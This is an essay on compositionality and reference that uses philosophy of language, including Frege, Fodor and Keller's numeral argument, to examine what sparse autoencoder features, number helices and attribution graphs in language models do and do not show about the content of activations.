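# Compositional representations and their referents: what structure in neural features does and does not show

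## Background: compositionality, reference and features

Compositionality is the principle that the content of a complex representation depends on the contents of its parts and on their arrangement. Philosophers and linguists developed the idea for sentences. Anyone who knows the words in "Caesar conquered Gaul" and the grammar that joins them knows what the sentence means. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, have since adopted a similar idea. They take the list of numbers that a network computes for a piece of text, split it into a few simpler components, name each one, and infer a meaning from the combination.

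Suppose a researcher decomposes a language model's internal state and finds two directions, one that appears when a text is about Texas and another that appears when a text is about capital cities. The researcher interprets them together as "the capital of Texas". The two directions alone don't justify that reading, because a text about Texan ranchers on holiday in Paris might produce both. Also, the phrase names Austin, and Austin is not made up of a state and the property of being a capital.

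### Three claims

Readings of this kind tend to run three claims together:

1. The representation has parts.
2. The contents of the parts, with their arrangement, fix the content of the whole.
3. The referent, meaning the thing in the world that the representation picks out, has parts that match the parts of the representation.

A theatre ticket labelled "F12" shows how the three claims differ. The first claim is that the labels are built from recurring parts, and someone who has seen only a pile of such tickets can tell that it is true, because the same letters and numbers appear on many of them. The parts might still mean nothing, since a cloakroom could print the same labels and hand them out in any order. The second claim is that the parts each refer to something and together determine what the label refers to. The seating plan shows that this is also true, because "F" picks out a row,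 "12" picks out a position, and the two together fix one seat. The third claim, that the seat itself has parts matching those of the label, is still false. The seat has a cushion and two armrests, but its parts do not include the number twelve or row F, which the seat is itself part of.

A referent with parts does not require a representation with parts. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who revived the hypothesis that people think in a mental language, made this point about belief in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*. When someone believes *P and Q*, what they believe may well be composed of *P* and *Q*. This, Fodor wrote, "does not, of course, entail the complexity of the mental state itself". He thought that mental states are complex too, but that this claim needed a separate argument.

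Other passages in the same literature are less careful. Bertrand Russell held that in a logically correct symbolism there is "a certain fundamental identity of structure between a fact and the symbol for it" (reported in Keller 2022, *Does Compositionality Entail Complexity?*). Fodor himself, writing with Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988, argued that a finite mind can express unboundedly many propositions only through "correspondences between parts of the expression and parts of the proposition" (quoted at length in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*). The finiteness of the mind is a good reason to expect reusable parts in the expression, but the passage gives no separate reason to expect parts in the proposition.

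### Content, referent, constituent, proposition

The *content* of a representation is what it says or is about, as that matters to truth, inference and behaviour. Its *referent* is the object, property, number or fact that it picks out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) sets out Gottlob Frege's reason for distinguishing the two. "Cicero" and "Tully" name the same Roman orator, yet someone who finds "Cicero is identical to Cicero" trivial can learn something from "Cicero is identical to Tully". Frege concluded that the names share a referent but differ in a second kind of meaning, which he called sense. Some philosophers reject this conclusion and hold that a name's content is simply its referent. On their view, a claim about how contents combine is also a claim about things in the world, which is one reason the second and third claims can look like one claim.

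A *constituent* is a part of a representation that has content of its own and recurs in other representations. In the sentence "Caesar conquered Gaul and Brutus wept", the first three words form a constituent, but the string "Gaul and Brutus" does not. Non-linguistic representations can have constituents too. On road signs, a red circle with a diagonal bar contributes much the same meaning whether the symbol behind it is a left-turn arrow or a truck.

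A *proposition* is what a declarative sentence expresses or what someone believes, and it determines the conditions under which the sentence or belief is true. Philosophers agree on very little else about propositions. Those who favour structured propositions think that the proposition that Caesar conquered Gaul has parts corresponding to "Caesar", "conquered" and "Gaul". Their main rivals identify it with something that has no such parts, such as the set of possible worlds in which Caesar conquered Gaul. The members of that set are worlds, which don't correspond to the individual words.

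### Why believe in compositionality, and in which version

The usual reasons for thinking that language is compositional are productivity and systematicity. *Productivity* is the capacity to understand indefinitely many new expressions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* gives the example "There is a cauliflower-shaped spacecraft from Saturn on television", which readers understand at once although few will have seen it before. By contrast, a speaker who has never come across the word "lugubrious" needs it explained. This difference makes sense if speakers work out the content of a sentence from words and grammar they already know.

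*Systematicity* is the pattern that people who understand certain expressions also understand recombinations of their parts. For example, anyone who understands "Mary is tall" and "Joe is short" also understands "Joe is tall" and "Mary is short". The pattern may not always hold. It is doubtful that everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch", and someone may know what a natural disaster and a wine selection are but not know what natural selection is.

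Both arguments are inferences to the best explanation, so a rival explanation would weaken them, and language models might supply one. They handle sentences that were not in their training data and recombine familiar material, but nobody has settled whether they use anything like a compositional semantics to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if they do not, then competence with new sentences is possible without compositional processing, and the inference from productivity to compositionality is weaker for humans too.

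A reader convinced by these arguments can still accept either of two versions of the conclusion, which differ over what it means for the parts to "fix" the whole.

*Functional determination* treats the contents of the parts as inputs and the content of the whole as an output. In symbols, for a rule of grammar $F$ that joins two expressions $e_1$ and $e_2$:

$$m(F(e_1, e_2)) = G(m(e_1), m(e_2))$$

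Here $m$ assigns each expression its meaning, and $G$ is the operation on meanings corresponding to the rule $F$. Suppose $F$ joins "Caesar" to "conquered Gaul". The meaning of the name is Caesar, and the meaning of the verb phrase, on one simple theory, is the set of people who conquered Gaul. $G$ then returns *true* if Caesar belongs to the set and *false* if he does not. Neither Caesar nor the set is a part of this truth-value.

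Keller uses *Building* to name the stronger claim that the meaning of the whole is made out of the meanings of its constituents. Building keeps the equation and adds that $m(e_1)$ and $m(e_2)$ are parts of the result. Under Building, the meaning of the French sentence "le chien aboie" ("the dog barks") literally contains the meaning of "chien". If the meaning is also the referent, then the referent is structured, with parts that match those of the expression.

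Functional determination is a surprisingly weak requirement. Take a language in which "le chien aboie" means that the dog barks, "le chat aboie" means that the cat dances, and "le chat pue" means that the skunk eats. If the language has no synonyms, this list is itself a function from parts and structure to meanings. Such a list would not help anyone understand a fourth sentence, so an explanation of productivity needs a procedure that speakers can carry out, not just the existence of a function. Building is a strong requirement, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that it goes beyond what philosophers normally mean when they call a language compositional. Keller argues from numerals that Building is false.

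### Activations as sums of directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. At each layer, and for each position in a text, a language model computes a list of numbers. This list is the *activation*, and if it has $d$ entries it is a vector, or a point, in a space of $d$ dimensions. (Some authors, including those of *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, keep the word for a single entry, the value of one neuron.)

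A *feature* is a property of the input that a network may represent. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines it precisely as a function from texts to numbers, such as how much a text is about dogs or whether it is a question. The value depends only on the text, so the feature exists whether or not any model represents it.

The *linear representation hypothesis* connects the two. In the notation of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, it reads:

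$$f(x) = z_1(x)a_1 + z_2(x)a_2 + \cdots + z_M(x)a_M$$

Here $x$ is the input text, $f(x)$ is the activation the model computes for it, and $M$ is the number of features. Each $z_i(x)$ is a number, the strength of feature $i$ in the text, and is zero when the feature is absent. Each $a_i$ is a direction, a list of $d$ numbers that is the same for every text. The idea goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier, smaller networks learned for individual words. For example, the vector for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

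An invented case with $d = 3$ shows the arithmetic. Let the Texas direction be $a_T = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the capital direction $a_C = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$. A text in which Texas has strength 2 and capital has strength 1 gives

$$2a_T + 1a_C = (1.2, 1.6, 0) + (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 2.2, 0.8)$$

The model holds only the last list. One might recover the strength of Texas from it by taking the dot product with $a_T$ (multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results). This gives 2.48 rather than 2, because the two directions are not at right angles and the capital feature contributes to the result. Garg and colleagues call this *interference*. Taking the dot product with $(5/3, 0, 0)$ instead avoids interference and gives exactly 2, since that vector is at right angles to $a_C$. Researchers call a vector used this way a linear probe. The example shows that the best probe for a feature need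 not point along the feature's own direction.

### More features than dimensions

Three dimensions are more than enough for two features. A language model has thousands of dimensions per layer, but it presumably has to represent far more features than dimensions. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, it stores them along directions that are not quite at right angles, and the resulting interference is tolerable because few features are active at once. Peng and colleagues give the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", which is about tennis, two named players, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory, and about almost nothing else that a text could be about.

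*Math for AI safety* (2026) considers a small example in which five features have directions in a plane that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. When features 1 and 2, which are neighbours on the pentagon, are both active, the activation is the sum of their directions. This sum lies between the two directions, and its dot product with each of them is higher than with any of the other three. If features 1 and 3 are active instead, with feature 2 between them, the sum points exactly along direction 2 and has about 0.62 of its length. The same activation could therefore come from features 1 and 3 at full strength or from feature 2 at about 0.62 strength, and it is impossible to tell which from the vector alone. Two dimensions are therefore too few for five features unless only one is active at a time.

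Suppose a model represents $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are active together. If any method of decoding is allowed, classical results show that the model needs on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions. If a linear probe must be able to read each feature, Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions suffice and that the number cannot be much smaller. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so superposition is feasible in principle. But linear readout needs more dimensions, so the hypothesis that a linear probe can recover each feature from an activation is stronger than the hypothesis that the activation is a sum of feature directions.

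Neither result identifies a feature in an actual network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that to do this, a researcher needs a hypothesis relating properties of the input to activations before estimating the directions. This is usually the linear representation hypothesis, but it may not hold everywhere. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

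### Sparse autoencoders, labels and steering

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network used to search for the directions automatically. Grindrod (2026) describes the standard design in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. The SAE takes an activation from the language model and is trained to reproduce it. It has a single hidden layer, often much wider than the activation, with tens of thousands or even millions of units. Each unit has a direction, and the output is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its unit fires.

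With so many units, the SAE could simply copy its input. The training objective therefore has two terms:

$$\lVert f(x) - \hat{A}\hat{z}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\hat{z}_i(x)|$$

The columns of $\hat{A}$ are the learned directions and $\hat{z}(x)$ lists how strongly each unit fires, so $\hat{A}\hat{z}(x)$ is the reconstructed activation. The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second adds up the firing strengths and penalizes the use of many units at once. The researcher sets the balance between the two terms with the number $\lambda$. Training adjusts the directions and the firing rules until the total is low, which produces a dictionary of *SAE features*. This does not establish that each entry matches a feature the language model itself uses, and researchers disagree about how similar different dictionaries for the same model are.

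Nothing in the training objective refers to Texas or capitals. Units get their names later, usually from another language model. That model receives passages that make a unit fire at various strengths, along with the words that the unit makes the original model more or less likely to produce next, and writes a short description. The label is therefore a hypothesis about the unit's pattern of firing. "Texas" might fairly describe a unit that fires on the state's name, one that fires on Texan cities, or one that fires on talk of oil and cattle, though these would be three features with different contents.

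*Steering* tests whether a direction affects what the model does, which a label alone doesn't show. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model is running, so that $f(x)$ becomes $f(x) + c\,a_i$, and watches the output. Grindrod recounts the best-known case, in which Templeton and colleagues (2024) steered the language model Claude along a Golden Gate Bridge direction until it talked only about the bridge and identified itself as the bridge. Such a result is good evidence that the direction has a causal role and that its label is roughly right. But researchers often have to push a feature well beyond its normal range to get a visible effect, and the model may then produce nonsense or repeat a single word. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also reports growing evidence that SAEs often do worse at steering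 than simpler linear methods.

If the SAE rebuilds the researcher's activation accurately, the labels "Texas" and "capital" remain accurate on new texts, and steering along either direction changes the output as its label predicts, the researcher has strong evidence that the activation has parts and fair evidence that each part has content. It does not follow that the activation's content consists of those two contents, even though adding the two directions gives the activation back. Grindrod compares this inference to printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many of the columns would be duplicates, and recombining them would rebuild a great many words, but no column would carry a piece of any word's meaning. He grants that SAE features have an advantage over strips of paper because people can interpret them, but that advantage comes from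 the labels and the steering experiments, not from the addition. The plus signs in the formula $f(x) = z_1(x)a_1 + \cdots + z_M(x)a_M$ add lists of numbers. The formula has no symbol for the content of the whole activation or for a referent, so it has no operation that adds meanings or things.

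## Numerals and number representations

Many philosophers infer from the compositionality of language that propositions have parts. Keller calls this inference the Compositionality Argument and sets it out in five steps:

1. Compositional expressions must have complex meanings.
2. Most sentences are compositional expressions.
3. So most sentences have complex meanings.
4. Propositions are the meanings of sentences in context.
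5. So propositions are, at least sometimes, complex.

"Complex" here means literally having parts, as a wall has bricks. An expression counts as compositional if competent speakers' understanding of it is productive and systematic. Hardly anyone disputes step 2. Some philosophers, following David Lewis, reject step 4, but Keller mostly grants it. He challenges step 1, which he calls the Frege-Russell Thesis.

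Frege argued that a few sounds can express a huge number of thoughts because thoughts have parts, or "building blocks", that "correspond to groups of sounds". Russell took it as a sign that a proposition is complex if someone who knows the words can understand it without having heard it before. Frege applied the correspondence between parts only to senses. He knew that it fails for referents, since the phrase "the capital of Sweden" contains "Sweden", but Sweden is not part of Stockholm.

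In their survey article *Compositionality*, Peter Pagin and Dag Westerståhl trace the picture of meanings as sums to the fourteenth-century logician John Buridan, who held that a complex expression signifies the sum of what its non-logical terms signify. Medieval logicians apparently lacked the general concept of a function, so they proposed one particular function, summing. Summing gives wrong results, because "All A's are B's" and "All B's are A's" have the same parts and would therefore mean the same. Functional determination allows other functions and assumes nothing about what meanings are.

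### Two names for sixty

Numerals are compositional. Few readers will have seen "6,346,191" before, but they know at once which number it names, and anyone who can read "68" can read "86". Suppose that the meaning of a numeral is the number it names. In decimal notation, the rule for a two-digit numeral is to multiply the number on the left by ten and add the number on the right:

$$m(\text{60}) = 10 \times m(\text{6}) + m(\text{0}) = 10 \times 6 + 0 = 60$$

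The rule for a Roman numeral of two letters is to add their values, unless the smaller comes first, in which case one subtracts it:

$$m(\text{LX}) = m(\text{L}) + m(\text{X}) = 50 + 10 = 60$$

$$m(\text{XL}) = m(\text{L}) - m(\text{X}) = 50 - 10 = 40$$

Both notations satisfy functional determination, with a different operation $G$ for each. If Building were true, sixty would consist of six and zero according to one notation, and of fifty and ten according to the other. Keller concludes that Building is false, since sixty can't be built out of two different sets of numbers.

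Subtraction rules out Building even if sixty could have all four numbers among its parts, as a cake divides into both halves and thirds. "XL" writes forty as ten less than fifty, so Building would make fifty a part of forty. The phrase "forty plus ten" would make forty a part of fifty, but two different things cannot each be a part of the other.

The Frege-Russell Thesis survives this argument because it is weaker than Building, requiring only that sixty have parts of some kind. Refuting it requires the further assumption that numbers are simple, meaning that they have no parts. Keller finds this plausible, and asks what a number would be built out of. One answer comes from set theory, where John von Neumann identified each number with the set of all smaller numbers, so six, zero, fifty and ten are all members of sixty. But fifty is not a member of forty, so the definition doesn't fit "XL".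 Ernst Zermelo's rival definition works equally well for arithmetic, but it makes the previous number a number's only member, so sixty's only member is fifty-nine. Paul Benacerraf pointed out this rivalry in 1965, and most philosophers take it as a reason not to identify numbers with sets.

If numbers have parts, they do not have them because of how we write them. "10" is a complex numeral and "X" is a simple one, but both name the same number, which has the same parts, if any, under either name.

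Cartesian coordinates are a second kind of counterexample. Someone who can find the point (2, 6) can also find (6, 2) and indefinitely many other points whose labels they have never seen. But each label names a point, which has no parts. Moving the origin one unit to the left changes the first point's label to (3, 6) without changing the point itself.

A follower of Frege might reply that a numeral's meaning is a sense, not a number. Keller answers that "10" and "X" are notational variants with the same sense, and that people who doubt that 10 = X haven't learned Roman numerals. This is convincing for ten, but less so for "1944" and "MCMXLIV", because a reader fluent in both systems may still have to work out that they match. The case against Building is therefore stronger if meanings are referents than if they are senses.

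### Compositionality as evidence

Compositionality doesn't prove that meanings are complex, but it might still be evidence that they are. Counting individual expressions won't show this, because infinitely many numerals and coordinates are evidence against it. One could count kinds of expression instead, but the obvious division is between sentences and everything else, and the other expressions would then provide little evidence about sentences.

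Complex propositions also don't seem to be the best explanation of why sentences are compositional. The sentence "Mathematics is reducible to logic" plausibly has the same meaning as the single word "logicism", but only the sentence is compositional. So the nature of the shared meaning can't explain why the sentence is compositional. Keller attributes the difference to how the meaning is determined.

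Richard Heck and Robert May suggest a more specific explanation. On the view they attribute to Frege, replacing a word with one that has a different sense always changes the sense of the whole, as one would expect if the whole contained the senses of its parts. But decimal numerals behave the same way, even though the numbers they refer to don't have the digits' values as parts. Changing one digit of "68" changes the number, because the rule $10a + b$ gives a different result for every pair of digits. One can even recover the six and the eight from sixty-eight by dividing by ten and taking the quotient and the remainder.

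Pagin's argument concerns speaking rather than understanding. A speaker who wants to express a thought doesn't search through English sentences until one fits, so perhaps she looks up the thought's parts in something like a reverse dictionary. Keller replies that if people think in a mental language, she can translate from a mental sentence, which may need parts even if the thought it expresses has none. He adds that people are much better at reading than at writing, which would be odd if writing were the same procedure in reverse.

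### Why sentences might be different

Numerals and coordinates are neither true nor false, so defenders of structured propositions can accept everything above and argue that sentences are a special case.

One argument that propositions have constituents is that a truth corresponds to a fact by sharing its structure. This depends on a disputed theory of truth. J. L. Austin, for example, held that truths correspond to facts without matching them part for part, and other philosophers deny that facts have parts. Scott Soames argued in 1989 that semantic theories must assign truth conditions to propositions systematically, which he thought possible only if propositions have constituents. The rule would be that a simple proposition is true if the object it contains has the property it contains. Keller suggests replacing "contains" with "is about". The proposition that Maggie is strong is then true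 if Maggie, the object it is about, has strength, the property it is about.

The substitution works, but it doesn't explain what makes a proposition about something. David Braun thinks structured propositions explain this, and he counts that among the strongest reasons for believing in them. On his view the proposition is about Maggie because she is a constituent of it. Keller objects that maps and pictures are about places and people they don't contain, so containment can't be the general explanation. He doesn't offer another one. Michael Jubien argues that something without parts could not represent a situation by its own nature. Descartes's souls and the God of classical theism, which are supposed to have no parts, would be counterexamples. Few philosophers now believe in either, but Keller doubts that Jubien's principle is obvious enough to refute both doctrines. Jeffrey King, Peter Hanks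 and Soames, in his later work, can't use the principle because they deny that propositions represent by their own nature. In *Representation and structure in the theory of propositions*, Speaks (2012) treats the claims that propositions represent and that they have structure as orthodoxies that need examination.

King has said that the arguments for structured propositions have always relied on verbs like "believes". Someone can believe that 1 + 1 = 2 without believing that arithmetic is incomplete. Both are true in every possible world, so if propositions were sets of worlds, the two beliefs would have the same content. This is a good argument against treating propositions as sets of worlds, and it does not depend on Building. According to Keller, it shows that propositions are fine-grained, but unstructured propositions can be fine-grained too. George Bealer, for instance, takes each proposition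 to be simple but associates it with a tree that lists the meanings of the words used to express it. Jennifer Wang prefers structured propositions because they help to explain why language is compositional, and a theory of simple propositions does not. Keller finds her reasoning too compressed to assess fully.

Matt Duncan's argument comes closest to the concerns of interpretability researchers. He says people can form indefinitely many beliefs because they recombine the parts of what they believe, as a child takes apart a Lego model and builds another. Keller replies that the recombined parts could belong to mental sentences instead of propositions. Nobody literally takes a proposition apart, since that would destroy it, just as taking apart a Lego model destroys the model. If the recombination isn't literal, it is unclear why propositions need literal parts.

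Defenders can also say that numerals are unrepresentative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) introduces propositions with two speakers who say the same thing, one with "Schnee ist weiss" and the other with "Snow is white". Their words match one for one, unlike the parts of "60" and "LX". But "It's raining" and "It's not the case that it's not raining" plausibly express the same proposition, even though only the second contains a word for negation.

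Keller concedes that other arguments may show propositions to be complex. He says only that the compositionality of language would have no important role in those arguments. Someone persuaded by King's point about belief can accept both claims.

### Numbers on a helix

Language models represent numbers in their own ways, and these representations also have parts. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. All three models take in a numeral such as "67" as a single token, the smallest unit of text they process, so they do not receive the digits 6 and 7 separately. Any structure in the activation must come from what the model learned in training.

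In GPT-J the activations for successive numbers partly follow a straight line and partly repeat, most strongly every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the activation for a number $a$ as

$$h(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The columns of $C$ are nine directions, which they fitted to the data. The first term grows steadily with $a$. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, and a point that goes round a circle while moving along a line traces a helix. They chose the period of 100 partly because the number system is decimal. The spike at 2 is also somewhat fragile, since it appears in an analysis of 360 numbers but not in one of 361.

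The positions on the four circles, as fractions of a full turn, are easy to work out for particular numbers:

| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 7/10 | 37/100 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60/100 |
| 67 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 7/10 | 67/100 |

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix, since a good fit alone doesn't show this. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation for that number with the helix's prediction for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. It rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activation. Keeping only the nine directions of greatest variation in the real activations raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. Fitting a helix to the numbers in random order had no such effect, and deleting the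 helix directions hurt performance about as much as deleting the whole activation. These results are strong evidence that the model uses the helix for addition. On multiplication by 1.5, integer division by 5 and a simple equation, the helix did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation, so the activation probably contains other information about the number.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by adding angles, as on a clock. For 37 + 25, the period-10 circle gives 7/10 + 5/10 = 12/10 of a turn, the same position as 2/10, and 2 is the last digit of 62. In GPT-J, attention heads (components that copy information between positions in the text) copy both numbers' helices to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 then produce the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. How layers 14 to 18 combine the angles is still unknown, and in Llama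 the helix for the sum explains less of the model's behaviour.

The circles may make addition more robust. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried adding numbers using only the straight line, which fitted GPT-J's activations almost perfectly, but they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right because even small errors in position lead to the wrong whole number.

### What the periodic components represent

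Any whole number $n$ can be written as $r + mT$, where $r$ is the remainder on division by $T$. The term $mT$ adds $m$ full turns to the angle, which leaves the position unchanged. A circle with period $T$ can therefore distinguish numbers only by their remainders. Period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and period 10 separates numbers by their last digit, which is why 37 and 67 differ in only one column of the table.

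Identifying a number's last digit requires both the cosine and the sine. On the period-10 circle, remainders 3 and 7 have the same cosine, about −0.31, and opposite sines. If the representation of a last digit is a constituent, that constituent is the pair of directions, since neither direction represents the digit alone.

GPT-J's mistakes fit this reading. Its wrong answers are ten too low in 45.7% of cases and ten too high in 27.9%, so they usually have the correct last digit.

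However, periodic structure alone is weak evidence that a system represents remainders. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every trained system they examined, including older word embeddings. The same spikes appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They then trained several small models on the same data and tested whether a linear probe could read the remainder from each number's vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 for remainders on division by 10 in a transformer, the architecture of most current language models. It did no better than chance in an LSTM, an older design, though the LSTM's signal at period 10 was stronger. Fu and colleagues explain this with a simple construction in which each number's vector is the sum of two terms. The size of the first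 term sets the strength of the spike. Increasing the second spreads out the numbers that share a remainder until they mix with numbers that have other remainders, and no linear probe can separate them.

Interventions are better evidence, and Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) carried out several on Llama-3.1-8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked it questions such as what month is six months after August. The model first adds six and eight to get 14 and only later converts this to February, rather than using a circle of twelve months. When they copied the relevant part of the activation into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases across the months task. Confusing 14 with 114 makes sense if the copied part encodes remainders, because both numbers leave the same remainders on division by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, the periods they had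 found.

Feucht and colleagues also learned directions for these periods from addition alone and used them to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. They had to multiply the normal signal by ten, so these directions may not control the answer by themselves. In one layer, they found 28 neurons that compute the sum in all the tasks, with separate groups for different periods.

The helix may not be as important in newer models. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) searched for the directions along which swapping the activations from two sums also swaps the model's answers. In Llama3.1-8B, the 11 directions that best matched the periodic pattern accounted for about 84% of the effect. In Gemma4-12B-it, which writes numbers one digit at a time, the 11 best-matching directions accounted for about 23% and the other 11 for about 7%, and the full effect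 appeared only with all 22 together. It is therefore reasonable to call remainders constituents of Llama's representation of a sum, but the same decomposition misses most of the effect in Gemma.

Where the decomposition works, the remainders and a rough indication of size jointly determine the number, just as the digits of "67" do. This is functional determination, and it gives no reason to think that a remainder is part of sixty-seven. Sixty-seven leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 10, but it also leaves 1 when divided by 3, 2 when divided by 5 and 4 when divided by 7. The last three remainders are enough to identify it among the numbers from 0 to 104, so a network could represent those numbers with periods of 3, 5 and 7. If the components of a representation were parts of the number, sixty-seven would have different parts in that network than in one that used a period of 10.

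Juan and colleagues gave Gemma sums as text and as images, and found that it represents the same numbers differently in each format. Directions learned from one format recovered on average only 53.2% of the effect in the other when the operation was the same, but rotating and rescaling the coordinates raised this to 91.4%. The relations between numbers are largely the same in both formats, although the directions differ. When the model computes 17 + 35 from text and then from an image, it represents the same number, 52, with different components.

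## The capital of Texas

In his 1892 essay "On Sense and Reference", Frege suggested that the referent of a part of an expression is itself part of the referent of the whole. He added that he was using "part" in a special sense and that the idea needed a new term. Heck and May, in *The Composition of Thoughts*, call the suggestion absurd given his other views, since it would make Annette a part of the father of Annette. Frege later withdrew it, writing that "we cannot say that Sweden is a part of the capital of Sweden". Rudolf Carnap, who attended Frege's lectures in 1913, recorded his revised view that the senses of a sentence's parts are parts of its sense, but the referents of its parts are not parts of its referent.

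Frege also used the distinction between sense and referent to explain reports of belief. "Austin" and "the capital of Texas" have the same referent but different senses. Suppose Ben knows that Austin is hot but thinks that Houston is the capital of Texas and that Houston is cool. Then "Ben believes that Austin is hot" is true and "Ben believes that the capital of Texas is hot" is false. Frege explained this by proposing that words inside a belief report refer to their usual senses, not their usual referents.

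Frege treated "the capital of ..." as an expression with a gap, which refers to a function outside belief reports. The function returns London for England, Berlin for the German Empire, and Austin for Texas. Replacing "Texas" with "the Lone Star State" doesn't change the result, because the function takes the state itself as input. This is functional determination without Building, because Texas fixes which city the phrase refers to but is not part of that city.

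### Whether senses have parts

Heck and May think Frege literally meant that a thought, his term for the sense of a sentence, consists of senses much as a table consists of a top and four legs. They argue that he needed this view to explain how "The evening star is a planet" and "The morning star is a planet" can differ in content although both names refer to Venus.

Bryan Pickel argues that Frege's own principles lead somewhere else, to the view that senses combine as referents do, by applying a function to an argument. Take "Ben believes that Austin is hot". Inside the report, "Austin is hot" refers to the thought it usually expresses, and "Austin" and "is hot" refer to their usual senses. Frege also held that a complex expression always refers to the value of a function, where one part of the expression refers to the function and the other parts refer to its arguments. If that holds inside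 the report too, then

$$S(\text{Austin is hot}) = S(\text{is hot})\big(S(\text{Austin})\big)$$

where $S$ gives the usual sense of an expression. The sense of "is hot" is a function that takes the sense of "Austin" and returns a thought, and a function's value does not normally contain the function or its argument.

Two proposals would avoid this problem. In Michael Dummett's, a predicate in a belief report refers to a function associated with its sense, rather than to the sense itself. In Kevin Klement's, the senses of predicates are incomplete things of a new type, neither functions nor objects. Pickel replies that Dummett is amending Frege rather than interpreting him, and that Klement's proposal contradicts Frege's statement that everything is either a function or an object.

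Frege continued to describe thoughts as having parts even while denying that referents combine in this way. But he warned that "we really talk figuratively" when we apply the relation of part and whole to thoughts. He also said that "A" and "A and A" have the same sense, which is hard to explain if each word contributes a literal part to the thought.

Heck and May argue that structured senses would explain why changing the sense of one word changes the whole thought. This argument faces a further difficulty. In Frege's notation, one can form "Austin is Austin" by putting the name into "... is Austin", or by putting it into both gaps of "... is ...". The first predicate means "is identical to Austin" and the second means "is identical to itself". London satisfies only the second, so the two predicates have different referents and therefore different senses. Yet completing either one with "Austin"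 produces the same sentence, which has one sense.

Pickel's argument shows what Frege's principles imply, which may not be what Frege believed. Pickel suggests that Frege never decided exactly how finely to distinguish senses. On both readings, someone who understands "the capital of Texas" grasps something other than the city. A language model that answers "Austin" names the right city, but it may have nothing that corresponds to the sense of the phrase.

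### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly answers "Austin". It might have worked out the state first and then its capital, or it might have memorized a similar sentence.

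The researchers drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how features influence each other and the output on a single prompt. They first trained a set of 30 million features to stand in for the model's neurons, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. They kept the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between positions in the text, and added error terms to make up for what the features failed to reproduce. They then traced how each feature influenced later ones, dropped the weak links, and grouped features with related meanings by hand.

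In the resulting graph, Dallas features promote Texas features. Features for the word "capital" promote a group called "say a capital", which in turn promotes "say Austin". The Texas features also promote "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that does not go through Texas.

The graph describes the stand-in features, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model output completions that were not capitals. They then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and collected the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model output "Sacramento". They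 also tried other places, and the features for some that were not US states had to be activated more strongly before the output changed.

The changed answers are the best evidence, because some of the effects on intermediate features are guaranteed by the method, which holds features before a chosen layer at their altered values. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present successes. The experiment therefore shows that a model can take this two-step route, but not how often models do.

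### Finding Austin and representing the capital of Texas

The Sacramento swap shows that the model uses a representation of Texas to arrive at Austin. The model could do this without forming a compound representation with the content *the capital of Texas*. The Texas features might make Texan words in general more likely, and the "say a capital" features might make capitals more likely. "Austin" would then be the most likely answer because both sets of features favor it. Nothing in this process needs to represent the capital as belonging to Texas, so the difficulty about the Texan ranchers in Paris remains.

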